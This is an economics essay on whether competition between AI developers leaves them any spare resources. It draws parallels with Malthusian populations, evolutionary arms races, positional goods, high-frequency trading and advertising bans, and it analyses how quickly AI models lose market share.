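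In a simple version of this model, income per person is *A* times the square root of *T/L*, where *A* is the level of technology, *T* is the amount of land and *L* is the number of people. Suppose 100 people live on 100 units of land, *A* is 1, and an income of 1 is just enough to keep the population steady. If *A* doubles, everyone's income doubles. The population then grows until it reaches 400, when income is back to 1 and people live no better than they did before.

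Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested this prediction in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* by comparing countries between the years 1 and 1500. They needed a measure of technology that didn't depend on population or income. As Collins explains in *Using the Malthusian model to measure technology*, they used how long ago each society had taken up farming, since early farmers had more time to develop better tools and methods. They found positive and statistically significant effects on population density, but the effects on income per person were not distinguishable from zero. The result held after they accounted for geography and climate, and when they used a more direct measure of technology. Historical incomes are hard to measure, so they could have missed a small effect on income.

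The closest parallel in the contest model is that new firms enter when efficiency makes competing cheaper. But the number of frontier developers may respond much more slowly than a population does, or hardly at all.

Even populations can take a long time to use up a gain. After the Black Death killed much of Europe's population, incomes rose by perhaps a factor of three, according to *Malthusian Dynamism and the Rise*. In a Malthusian model, this prosperity should disappear once the population recovers, but people can be better off for generations before that happens. The pattern of scarcity that Ashraf and Galor found lasted for thousands of years, but it did eventually end. They note that income per person has risen tenfold in the past two centuries. Technology improved faster than populations could grow, and later many families chose to have fewer children.

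### Races that stall, cycle or end

*Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) is the most direct challenge to the Red Queen hypothesis. It argues that most species hardly change for most of their history, sometimes for millions of years, which would be impossible if they constantly had to adapt to each other. Improving one trait usually makes another worse. For example, a thicker shell protects a snail but takes energy that it could have used to reproduce. Once a species is close to the best compromise, natural selection mostly keeps it as it is.

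Vermeij and Roopnarine also give many examples of species that get by in poor conditions. Lizards of many species often have empty stomachs. Hermit crabs tend to live in shells so small that they produce fewer eggs than they could. These animals are short of resources in the sense of a high shadow price, since more food or a larger shell would help them. Yet they show no sign of continuous adaptation. So we can't infer an escalating race from scarcity alone, whether among animals or among AI companies that want more chips.

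AI developers may avoid this kind of stall for some time, because each dollar keeps buying them more. Trees stop growing taller partly because they get no such gains. If the energy needed to make wood fell several-fold every year, the best height for a tree would keep increasing. Vermeij and Roopnarine similarly argue that species can improve without giving up something else when more energy becomes available, as happens when the climate warms or nutrients become more plentiful. They think such periods are rare and compare them to economic growth. By this reasoning, the race between AI developers should slow down if efficiency stops improving.

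Some arms races continue without producing lasting progress. *Red Queen dynamics in multi-host and multi-parasite interaction system* describes cycles in which parasites adapt to the most common type of host, that type declines, and another replaces it until the parasites adapt to that one too. No type wins permanently, but none has to keep improving, because an old defence can become useful again once parasites have lost the ability to overcome it. AI developers are less likely to go through such cycles, because an old model doesn't become competitive again when its rivals change.

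To find out how often all the species in a community would keep evolving, Vermeij and Roopnarine built a game with three species. Each species has one trait, and a change in it pushes the other two species' traits up or down. Each of these six influences can be positive or negative, which gives 64 possible games. All three species keep changing in the same direction in only three of the games. In 53 of them, every species either stays the same or moves back and forth.

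This is less reassuring about AI than it seems, because one of the three exceptional games is the one that most resembles developers who respond to each other's larger models by training larger ones. In that game, all six influences are positive, so an increase in any trait raises the other two, which raise it in turn, and all three increase forever. The count of 64 also treats every combination as equally likely and ignores how strong each influence is. Still, not every firm responds to a rival by doing more. In the earlier contest, a firm reduced its effort slightly when only its rival became more efficient.

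A race can also end with one side ahead. Rough-skinned newts in western North America carry tetrodotoxin, a poison strong enough to kill most predators. Frozen Evolution's *Coevolution often resembles an arms race* describes how common garter snakes that eat these newts have evolved resistance. In some places the snakes are so resistant that they can safely eat even the most poisonous newts nearby. The life-dinner principle helps explain how a predator could win, because a snake that eats a newt too poisonous for it dies rather than just missing a meal. These snakes could lose some resistance and still eat the local newts, so they have slack in this race, though they may have none in others, such as avoiding hawks.

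The resources that species compete for can also grow. Vermeij and Roopnarine cite evidence that the concentration of phosphate in seawater, which limits how much life the oceans can support, rose nearly sevenfold over several hundred million years. Burrowing animals bring buried nutrients back into use, and birds carry nutrients from the sea to the land. When resources grow, even species that harm each other can improve at the same time, as in the contest with a growing prize.

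### How firms differ from species

Extinction data record when a group disappeared, but not how much food or energy its members had in reserve while it survived. A species could face a constant risk of extinction even if most of its members had plenty of stored fat. So even if Van Valen's law held everywhere, it would not show that AI developers have no resources to spare.

Firms, unlike trees, can also foresee what a race will cost them. Every tree in a forest would eventually benefit if all their trunks were shorter, but that shared benefit can't make shorter trunks spread, because natural selection favours whichever trees reproduce more now. A company's managers can see in advance that they and a rival would both be better off spending less. But foresight can also make a race worse, because a developer that expects its rivals to expand may order chips years before it needs them.

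Copying probably makes competition between firms faster than competition between species. A useful mutation in an animal usually stays among its descendants, so a rival species has to evolve its own response. An AI developer can read about a rival's technique or hire someone who knows how to use it. The faster a private technique is copied, the more briefly it eases a firm's shortage of resources.

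Mergers reduce total spending on competition. If two of the three firms in the earlier contest merged and competed as one, total spending on a prize of 100 would fall from 66.7 to 50. Competing species can't combine like this. Van Valen accepted that species sometimes form coalitions, but thought these were not generally the best available.

Organisms can cooperate when it benefits them immediately, as flowers and bees do, but they can't promise to hold back next year if a competitor does the same. Firms can make such promises in a contract and agree on penalties for breaking them. AI developers could therefore try to write a common rule themselves, whereas breeders had to impose one on wheat.

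## What positional competition among people and firms shows

People, like trees in a forest, can use a lot of resources trying to get ahead of each other and end up no further ahead. Economists can study this more directly than biologists can, because they can ask people what they would choose and observe what companies do.

### Goods that growth can't supply

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term *positional good* in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He wanted to explain why people in rich countries valued economic growth highly even though its results kept disappointing them. In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Hirsch argued that growth can't satisfy the desire for positional goods such as social distinction, exclusive access or leadership. As people get richer and have enough food and clothing, they want more positional goods, so each further increase in output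 does less for them.

Hirsch never gave a short definition of a positional good. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs one from his examples, which include paintings by old masters, land by the sea and senior jobs. By this definition, a positional good is scarce, and its supply can't be increased much, at least in the short or medium term, without a loss of quality. When more people want such a good, they may crowd it, as on a once-quiet beach, bid up its price, or have to do more to qualify for it. Suppose 100 people compete for ten senior jobs and employers choose the best educated. If every applicant studies for an extra year, 90 of them still won't get a job, and the 100 years of extra study are wasted unless they make the applicants better at their work.

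This argument can be taken too far. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, rejected the idea that growth only raises the price of scarce positional goods. Tyssedal also points out that competition for these goods isn't always zero-sum, because their supply can often grow a little. For example, builders can add a few houses to a pleasant suburb without spoiling it.

AI developers compete for some things that are positional in Hirsch's sense, such as experienced AI researchers. The number of these researchers can't grow much in a year, so if every developer has more money to spend on them, the researchers' pay rises and most developers end up with about as many as before. This would happen even if no developer cared about its rank.

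### Spending that lowers other people's rank

The American economist Robert Frank uses "positional good" to mean a good whose value depends heavily on how it compares with what other people have, which is the sense applied to compute earlier. The two meanings overlap at the top of any ranking, since only one company can have the best model.

Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house when everyone else has 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house when everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday when others have six than two weeks when others have one. So housing is more positional than holiday time.

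In Frank's account, this difference starts an arms race. A family that works longer hours to buy a bigger house gains rank in housing and loses rank in leisure. It makes the trade because it cares more about its rank in housing. If it cared equally about both, the loss would cancel the gain. Its neighbours make the same trade, so they all end up with bigger houses and less leisure, but the same ranks as before.

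The harm that each family does to the others is a *positional externality*, meaning that it falls on people who had no part in the purchase. *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (Frank, 2008) gives the example of job candidates who start wearing expensive tailored suits to interviews. The other candidates then make a worse impression in clothes that were good enough before.

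Frank thinks such effects can spread through a whole society. When the richest people build larger houses, people slightly less rich want larger ones too, and so on down the income scale. The median new American house grew by more than 30 percent between 1980 and 2001, from under 1,600 square feet to over 2,100, while the median earner's income rose only about 15 percent over roughly the same period. This is some evidence for Frank's view, but cheaper mortgages or changes in who was buying new houses could also explain some of the growth.

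### Do people really care about rank?

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway put choices like Frank's to people at the Harvard School of Public Health in *Is More Always Better?* (1998). About half said they would accept half as much income if it meant earning more than everyone else. Far fewer cared whether their holidays were longer than other people's.

These answers may overstate how much people want to outrank others. Celse (2012), in *Is the positional bias an artefact?*, repeated the survey with an extra option in which everyone had the same, and most people chose it. Some of the original respondents may have disliked earning less than others without particularly wanting to earn more than them. Greene and Nelson (2007), in *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?*, found that answers changed with the structure of the survey, and argued that people's actual choices show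 they care more about real income than rank.

In *Choosing Your Pond*, Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2017) surveyed 1,100 American medical students who were deciding where to spend their years of hospital training. Trainee doctors earn similar salaries everywhere, but the same salary buys more in a cheap city and ranks higher in a poor one. Each student named two favourite programmes and estimated living costs and incomes in both cities. The researchers then gave the students statistics from randomly chosen sources. For example, a student expecting $55,000 in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, might learn that this was more than 71 percent of local earners made, or more than 63 percent, depending on the source. Because the sources were assigned at random, the researchers could test whether beliefs about rank affected the choice.

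Students slightly preferred programmes where their income would rank higher locally. A one-point rise in local rank raised the chance of choosing a programme by 0.19 percentage points, and 1 percent more purchasing power raised it by 0.20. Bottan and Perez-Truglia conclude that rank and purchasing power matter about equally, but this assumes that one point of rank is comparable to 1 percent of purchasing power. Students cared much more about a programme's prestige and their career prospects. Those in relationships preferred to be richer than their neighbours, while single students preferred to be poorer, possibly because they wanted to meet richer partners.

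So the evidence that people care about rank for its own sake is mixed. That matters less for companies, which can need a high rank even if they don't value it for its own sake. Frank makes a similar point about families, who have to keep up with local spending on housing if they want to live near a good school. An AI developer has to keep up with its rivals if its customers will otherwise leave.

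### A race measured in millionths of a second

High-frequency trading is the closest parallel that economists have measured in detail. Trading firms use computers to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, partly to profit from out-of-date prices. Suppose a trader on one exchange is offering a share for £10.00 when its price on another exchange jumps to £10.01. Other traders, who all learn of the jump at the same time, race to buy at £10.00 before the seller can cancel the offer. The exchange handles orders one at a time, so a trader who is ahead by a millionth of a second gets the whole penny of profit.

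The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied one such race in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), summarised by Romero in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (2015). They compared the prices of a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded around New York, both of which track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Whenever the prices briefly moved apart, a fast trader could buy the cheaper investment and sell the other. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit from each gap stayed about the same.

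Traders had become more than ten times faster, but the profit from being fastest had not shrunk. A firm fast enough to win in 2005 would have won almost nothing in 2011 with the same equipment, and the winners in 2011 had as much reason as ever to buy more speed. In 2010 a company opened a $300 million cable that cut the round-trip time for data between Chicago and the New York area by about 3 milliseconds. Within a few years, microwave links were faster than the cable.

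The same pattern appears when governments publish economic news. *Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (2016) found that prices responded within five milliseconds and that this response had sped up in recent years. Yet profits from trading quickly hadn't risen. They were roughly $19,000 per announcement in the S&P 500 fund and $50,000 in the futures.

Budish and his co-authors estimated that the race between Chicago and New York was worth about $75 million a year, but it is only one of many. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, set out to measure all the races on one exchange. Ordinary trading records list only successful orders, so the researchers obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. They identified a race when several traders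 went after the same price and some of them failed.

Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner was most often 5 to 10 millionths of a second ahead. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's and won only because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. The average race was worth about £2, but races made up 22 percent of trading in these shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prizes total about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

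Other investors pay for this, because anyone who offers to trade at a fixed price risks losing a race and so offers them a slightly worse price to make up for it. For every £10,000 traded outside the races, losses from the races came to about 53 pence, while investors paid a little over £3 in total to trade immediately. Ending the races would therefore make immediate trading about 17 percent cheaper.

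These studies measured the prize, not what traders spent to win it. In Budish, Cramton and Shim's model, new firms join the race until total spending on speed equals the prize. In London, however, six firms won 82 percent of the races, so the leaders may well have kept some profit, as in a contest with few entrants. The size of the prize also limits what firms can sensibly spend, so a race like this could go on for decades without leaving them short of money.

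AI developers face a less extreme contest than high-speed traders. A developer with the second-best model can still sell it, while a trader who is a millionth of a second late gets nothing. A better AI model can also do work that the old one couldn't, whereas an investor gains very little when trades take five microseconds instead of ten.

### Changing the rules of the race

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*, which would collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together at a single price. If several traders noticed that a £10.00 offer was out of date, they would have to outbid each other, pushing the price towards £10.01. The seller would then get most of the penny that now goes to the fastest buyer.

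If an exchange held an auction every tenth of a second, being faster would rarely help. A trader who could react 10 microseconds sooner than the others would benefit only if news arrived in the 10 microseconds of each 100,000-microsecond interval when that trader could still get an order in and the others couldn't. That would happen one time in 10,000. Traders would have much less reason to spend millions on a faster connection, and nobody would need to limit what they spend.

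In early 2019 all 13 American stock exchanges still traded continuously. Exchanges make money by selling traders fast data and space next to the exchange's computers, so they may not want to make speed worthless. It is also hard to see how a batch auction for AI models would work. But a rule that made a short lead less valuable might have a similar effect. For example, large customers could compare models only twice a year and sign contracts that lasted until the next comparison. A developer could then spend another month on testing without losing those customers, unless the comparison fell in that month.

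### The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising

To reduce smoking, Congress banned cigarette advertisements on American television and radio starting on 2 January 1971. The ban was also a test of whether a common rule can save competitors money. If advertisements mostly persuade smokers to change brands, each company has to advertise because the others do, and they could all save money by stopping together.

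At first, they did spend less. According to the Federal Trade Commission, their spending on advertising and promotion fell from about $361 million in 1970 to about $252 million in 1971. It stayed near that level for two more years, then rose to about $307 million in 1974. That was still less than before the ban, even though prices in general had risen by about a quarter.

*The effect of the 1971 advertising ban on behavior* (Gallet, 1999) describes how some of the money moved immediately from television and radio to newspapers and magazines. Later, the companies turned to promotions such as discounts and free gifts. Advertisements made up 82 percent of their marketing budgets in 1970, 67 percent in 1980 and 21 percent in 1990. The ban was a common rule, like the one breeders imposed on wheat, but it covered only one way of competing.

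The effect on profits is harder to isolate, because the ban changed more than advertising costs. A 1979 Cato Institute article pointed out that the anti-smoking messages broadcasters had carried as a public service went off the air along with the advertisements. The article called the ban one of the neater examples of an industry using regulation for its own purposes. Cigarette sales rose after the ban, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*. If profits rose too, higher sales might have contributed as well as lower advertising spending.

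The ban may also have protected existing brands. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) compared smokers' purchases before and after the ban. Smokers became more likely to keep buying the same brand, which would make it harder for a new company to enter the market. They also paid more attention to price and less to the remaining advertising, which may help explain why the companies moved towards discounts.

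A limit on one kind of AI spending could have similar results. If governments capped the size of training runs, developers would save some compute at first, but they could use it to let their models reason for longer or to run more small experiments. Their rivals would then have to respond. The cap would give developers lasting slack only if these alternatives were much less effective at winning customers. Cigarette companies seem to have found promotions effective enough to spend most of their marketing budgets on them by 1990.

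### Rivalry can make survivors stronger

Competition can use up resources and still leave the competitors better at what they do. *The Red Queen in organizational evolution* (Barnett and Hansen, 1996) applies the Red Queen hypothesis to companies, with learning in place of evolution. When one company learns to compete better, its rivals have a reason to learn too.

Barnett and Hansen tested this on banks in Illinois by estimating how a bank's history of competition affected its risk of failing. Banks that had faced competition recently were less likely to fail, which suggests that they had learned from it. Competition in the distant past made banks more likely to fail. Barnett and Hansen attribute this to a *competency trap*, in which an organisation keeps relying on skills that used to work. Facing many generations of rivals was also harmful, perhaps because a bank that adapts to one kind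 of competitor can become less suited to another.

The surviving banks probably became stronger partly by learning. Competition might also have made them look stronger by driving weak banks out of business, as in the simulation of marine genera described earlier. If that were the whole explanation, banks that had survived competition long ago should also have been tougher than average, but they were more likely to fail.

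Rivalry may have done something similar for AI developers. A company that has had to match a competitor's model every few months has probably become very good at training models and finding chips. These skills are worth having even if they don't leave the company with spare money. They may be less useful if the company later has to do something different, such as proving to a regulator that a system is safe.

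### Which AI spending is positional

One way to tell whether spending is positional is to ask whether it would still be worthwhile if every rival did the same. Serving customers mostly passes this test, because a useful answer benefits the customer whatever other companies do. So does work that makes models cheaper to run. Advertising that only persuades people to switch chatbots fails it, and so does rushing to release a model a week before a competitor. Paying a researcher more to leave a rival mostly fails too, unless the researcher does better work in the new job.

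Training a better model is partly positional, much like education. Hirsch's son Donald, in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, points out that a degree can help one person get a job ahead of another, but that an educated workforce can also make everyone more prosperous. A better AI model can likewise take customers from a rival and do things that no model could do before.

Suppose a new model costs a developer 50 to train. The developer would earn 30 from new uses and another 40 from customers it took from its only rival. With no rival, it would earn only 30, so it wouldn't train the model. With a rival, it gains 20 if it alone trains a model and loses 40 if only the rival does. If both train one, neither takes the other's customers, and each loses 20. Each does better by training whatever the other does, so both train and both lose money.

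Now suppose that a better algorithm halves the cost to 25. Both developers train the model and each makes a profit of 5, and a developer with no rival would train it too. So rivalry made them build the model earlier, when it cost twice as much, but they would have built it eventually anyway. If costs keep falling quickly, much of the positional spending in AI may be the extra cost of having each model sooner.

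Frank's comparison of houses and holidays suggests that developers would take the money for this competition from safety testing. Customers can easily compare how well two models write code, but they can hardly tell how carefully each company looked for dangerous behaviour before release. A developer that moves researchers from testing to improving its model's coding therefore gains more standing with customers than it loses. If customers could compare testing just as easily, developers might compete to do more of it.

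## How quickly rivals erase the value of a model

How much a developer gains by having a model sooner depends on how long customers keep paying for it once rivals release better ones. A trained model works as well two years after its release as it did on the first day, but it can lose most of its value because customers compare it with whatever else they can buy.

Economists call an asset's loss of value with age *depreciation*. Zhang and colleagues measured it for AI models using the same OpenRouter records they used to study prices. They treated each version of a model as a separate product with a fixed level of capability. They estimated each version's weekly revenue from February 2024 to October 2026 by multiplying the tokens it processed by its list price. They combined many benchmark results into one scale of capability, and counted a version as frontier if it ranked in the top tenth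 when it went on sale.

### Half the share in twelve weeks

Customers take a few weeks to adopt a new model, so Zhang and colleagues measured each version's decline from four weeks after its first sales. Twelve weeks after that point, the median frontier version had lost half of its share of OpenRouter's revenue. After a year it had lost about 96 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, rose to 18 percent of revenue but was below 1 percent a year after its launch. Price cuts explain almost none of the decline, because developers compete by releasing new versions and seldom change the price of one already on sale.

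How quickly a frontier version lost its share of tokens depended on what people used it for. In programming, the share halved in nine weeks. In role-play that took about seven months, and in translation the share didn't fall during the first year. A developer that sold mostly translation would be under much less pressure to keep releasing models. Programming makes up about half the use that OpenRouter classifies, so it largely determines the overall rate.

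Zhang and colleagues give their rates in *log points*, where a fall of *x* log points leaves *e* to the power −*x* of the original amount. Their central estimate for a frontier version is a fall of 3.2 log points a year, which leaves about 4 percent. Different ways of measuring the decline gave rates from 2.4 to 3.6 log points, or losses of 91 to 97 percent.

### Who gains the lost share

The researchers used older versions with unchanged prices as a reference point to find out who gained the share that a version lost. They assumed that these older versions were as attractive as before, so any fall in their combined share must have gone to something newer. They estimated that newer versions from other developers took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took 10 to 14 percent, or about a third if customers switch more readily between one developer's models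 than to a rival's. Rivals took about two thirds under another definition of a frontier version.

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced its own predecessor. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* concludes more generally that demand for a new model rarely comes from people who were using another developer's model.

Both results can be right, because a version can lose share without losing customers. Suppose a version has 100 of a market's 200 customers, and a rival then releases a model that attracts 1,800 people who had never bought AI before. The first version keeps all its customers, but its share falls from 50 percent to 5 percent. OpenRouter grew so fast that much of what rivals gained was probably new business.

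Newer models also replaced older ones within individual applications. Zhang and colleagues studied 277 applications, such as coding assistants, and found that a frontier version's share within an application fell by about 5 percent a week, compared with about 7 percent a week for its share of the whole marketplace over the same period. So the decline didn't come from the failure of applications that relied on old models.

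### A formula for the decline

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict the rate of decline from *θ*, how much customers care about capability. In their model, a version's appeal to customers is proportional to *e* to the power *θk*, where *k* is its capability. Its market share, *s*, is its appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on sale.

If every rival's capability grows by *g* a year while this version stays the same, each rival's appeal grows at a rate of *θg*. Rivals make up 1 − *s* of total appeal, so the total grows at *θ*(1 − *s*)*g*, and this version's share falls at the same rate.

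The estimate of *θ* is 2.74 per standard deviation of capability, and the best available model improved by 1.03 standard deviations a year (*g*). A typical frontier version had 1.6 percent of the market in its first year, so 1 − *s* is 0.984. Multiplying the three numbers gives a fall of 2.78 log points a year, or 94 percent. A separate measurement of the share other products took, which did not use *θ* or *g*, gave 2.56 log points, or 92 percent.

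The formula was less accurate for particular uses. It was about right on average across the twelve that OpenRouter tracks, but shares in programming fell 38 percent faster than predicted, and shares in translation were predicted to fall but didn't.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how fast a developer would lose market share if it stopped releasing models. A developer with 27 percent of the market, about what each leading developer had in early 2026, would lose 87 percent of its share in a year (2.07 log points). If every developer of closed models stopped at once, each would still lose share to open-weight models and other alternatives, but only 41 percent in a year (0.53 log points). So most of the pressure on a leading developer comes from a few close rivals.

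### Falling share and steady revenue

A model version's revenue can hold steady while its market share falls sharply. A version with 12 percent of a $100 million market earns $12 million. If the market grows to $1.2 billion and the version's share falls to 1 percent, it still earns $12 million.

Revenue on the OpenRouter marketplace grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model version's first year, and the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 percent less than it had near the start. The median excludes versions that developers had already withdrawn, which lost share faster.

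OpenRouter also grew faster than the AI industry's largest companies. OpenAI's total revenue grew about threefold a year (1.1 log points), and Anthropic's about 4.5-fold (1.5 log points). If the market had grown at those rates, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent in its first year. A developer that stopped improving its models might therefore keep a useful income for some months, but its rivals would have far more money to spend on chips and researchers.

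The rate of decline can also be used to roughly estimate the cost of a delay. If a developer holds back a finished model for a month of extra testing, its rivals have another month to improve, and the model's share is about 23 percent lower at every stage of its life. But each stage also comes a month later, and if the market grows at 1.5 log points a year, it will have grown enough in that month that the model's revenue is only about 13 percent lower. The true cost is probably smaller, since some customers would keep paying for the developer's previous model during the delay. But it is large enough to explain why a developer might be reluctant to wait.

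Developers also have little time to recover what they spend on training. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a version that cost between $100 million and $1 billion to train would need revenue of roughly $300 million to $3 billion a year within a month of launch. The estimate assumes that the developer keeps 60 percent of revenue after paying to serve customers. In practice, developers often build several versions from one large training run, which lets them spread the cost.

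### What a developer keeps

When a developer replaces a version, it keeps the data, methods and partly trained models that went into the old one. Zhang and colleagues call this carried-forward capability. To estimate how long it lasts, they found 47 months in which a developer's own release sharply raised its position relative to the five leading developers. On average, that position was 0.51 standard deviations higher in the month of the release, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. Fitting a constant rate of decline to data like these gave 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, an annual loss of 39 to 50 percent.

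| Asset | Log points lost per year | Percentage lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier version's revenue share | 3.2 | 96 |
| A developer's carried-forward capability | 0.5 to 0.7 | 39 to 50 |
| Software a company writes for itself (US official rate) | 0.40 | 33 |
| Servers that a company writes off over six years | 0.28 | 24 |

The figure for carried-forward capability is very uncertain. One of the estimates behind it is 0.74 log points, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.42, or a yearly loss of 16 to 76 percent. The figure also describes developers that kept improving their models, and one that stopped would presumably lose its lead faster.

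Developers last longer than their models. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten most-used models of December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. Anthropic had the highest weekly revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, even as its newer models kept replacing its older ones. It stayed ahead by releasing new models often, typically about a week after a rival's release.

### How much investment is replacement

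If versions lose value this quickly, most of what a developer spends on new ones goes to replacing the old. Suppose a developer's versions are worth 100 in total, and it wants that value to grow at 1 log point a year. Depreciation removes value at a rate of 320 a year, so the developer has to invest at that rate to stay at 100, plus another 100 a year to grow. Of every 420 invested, only 100, or 24 percent, is a net addition. If it grows at half that rate, the net addition is 50 out of 370, or 14 percent. This is how Zhang and colleagues conclude that only a seventh to a quarter of investment in versions adds to their total value.

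Customers get a better model each time, so the rest isn't necessarily wasted. The calculation also doesn't cover all of a developer's research spending, some of which builds capability that lasts. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish what share of their research compute goes into new model versions. For 2025, the net addition would be about a fifth to a quarter of their research compute if all of it went into versions, and about two fifths if half did.

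Replacing models on this scale helps explain how a developer's spending can rise every year without leaving it any spare resources. The developer can cut this spending only if it is willing to fall behind its rivals.

### Whether the race is wasteful

Competition can drain rivals' resources and still benefit everyone else. Economists call the profit that a company takes from its rivals *business stealing*. It gives each company too much reason to invest, because part of what the company gains is what its rivals lose. But customers also gain from a better model, and if they would have paid more than its price, the developer doesn't capture all of that benefit. This gives it too little reason to invest.

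The estimate that business stealing is about three quarters of the uncaptured benefit is based on market shares. In early 2026, a typical leading developer had 27 percent of the market, its main rivals together had 54 percent, and open-weight models and other alternatives had 19 percent. When the developer improves its model, it draws customers from the others in proportion to their shares, so 54 out of every 73 customers it gains, a fraction of 0.74, come from the main rivals. Zhang and colleagues show that if developers charge the most profitable price, business stealing is the same fraction of the uncaptured benefit. With other assumptions about prices and profit margins, the fraction ranges from 0.15 to 0.89.

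Any ratio below 1 means too little investment, but this assumes that rivals don't change their strategies. The researchers therefore simulated two developers deciding each month whether to release a model. When a release cost 0.6 percent of the market's annual revenue, each developer released four models a year. If they colluded to raise their joint profit, each released three. A planner who also counted the benefit to customers would have chosen six to twelve, depending on how strongly customers respond to price. At some other release costs, the simulation never settled into a stable pattern.

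The collusion result agrees with the contest model, in which two rivals would make more money if both did less, but their customers would be worse off.

These calculations leave out the risk of a catastrophe, which could reverse the result. Suppose an improvement gives buyers $1 of benefit that they don't pay for and takes 74 cents of profit from rivals. If it also caused more than 26 cents of expected harm to other people, developers would be investing too much rather than too little. The calculations also leave out benefits to other people, such as patients who receive a drug that AI helped to discover, so including all the harms and benefits could change the answer in either direction.

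### Customers who stay

OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one line of code, so they are probably among the quickest to leave. Large companies switch more slowly. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that only 11 percent of business teams changed their AI provider in a year, while 66 percent moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. Demirer and colleagues found that even among firms using several models, most sent over 90 percent of their usage to one model.

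A developer with loyal customers can release a model a month late without losing many of them, but their loyalty doesn't protect its share of new spending. OpenAI's share of what businesses spent on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent. Businesses mostly added a second provider instead of dropping the first.

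With consumer products such as ChatGPT, the developer usually moves users to a new model on the day of release, so the old version disappears quickly but the developer keeps the users. The 96 percent figure is best read as the risk a model version faces among customers who are free to leave.

Zhang and colleagues are also unsure how strongly customers respond to price, as their wide range of price elasticities showed. This uncertainty matters a good deal for comparing business stealing with uncaptured benefit, but hardly at all for the speed of the decline, which they observed directly.

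### Catching up by copying

A developer's lead also depends on how easily others can copy it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A poorer company could try to keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training its model on the output of the leaders' models.

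Poorer companies probably have no advantage in invention. Researchers need a lot of compute to test ideas, and leading companies can pay more for talent. Most of the important recent advances came from companies with plenty of compute, although a shortage may push a company to try riskier and more efficient methods.

Rivals can copy ideas quickly. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers released similar models within months, some using several times less compute. Within seven months, a small academic team nearly matched Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But the leaders can copy too, especially from companies that publish their models. And a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the rival moved further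 ahead.

The most promising way for a poorer company to catch up is to train its model on a leader's answers, a method often loosely called *distillation*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train smaller ones. One with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 94 percent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97 percent. But on a harder competition test, one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 29 percent, against R1's 80 percent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could shrink a tenfold disadvantage in compute severalfold, but not remove it.

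The best open-weight models stay close behind the best closed models, trailing them by an average of four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Zhang and colleagues put the gap at 0.39 standard deviations of capability, down from 0.76 in early 2024. At the frontier's usual pace, 0.39 is about four and a half months of progress. The gap varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs.

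As open-weight models catch up, closed developers have to improve faster to hold their share. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if all closed developers stopped improving, the narrower gap would make them lose share about twice as fast, at 1.09 log points a year instead of 0.53 (66 percent a year instead of 41). An agreement among the leading companies to slow down would therefore protect them less than it once would have.

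A leading developer can make distillation harder by keeping its best model private or selling it only to selected customers. But the developer then gives up revenue during the first few months, when the model is worth the most.

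## What AI developers spend and what they lack

A developer whose models lose most of their market share within a year has to keep training new ones. Merely matching its existing models would cost less each time, but it wants better ones and usually has more customers to serve each month, so its bills keep rising.

### What standing still would save

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and they attributed about a factor of 3 to better algorithms. Zhang and colleagues found that it fell more slowly, by 71 percent a year, so a customer could buy about 3.4 times as much for the same money after a year.

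Chips are also getting better at running models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold. So each unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. A developer that rents its chips may not get the full benefit, because rents can rise, as they did by about 30 percent in early 2026.

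Developers' bills have still grown enormously. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its rate of spending roughly quadrupled each year.

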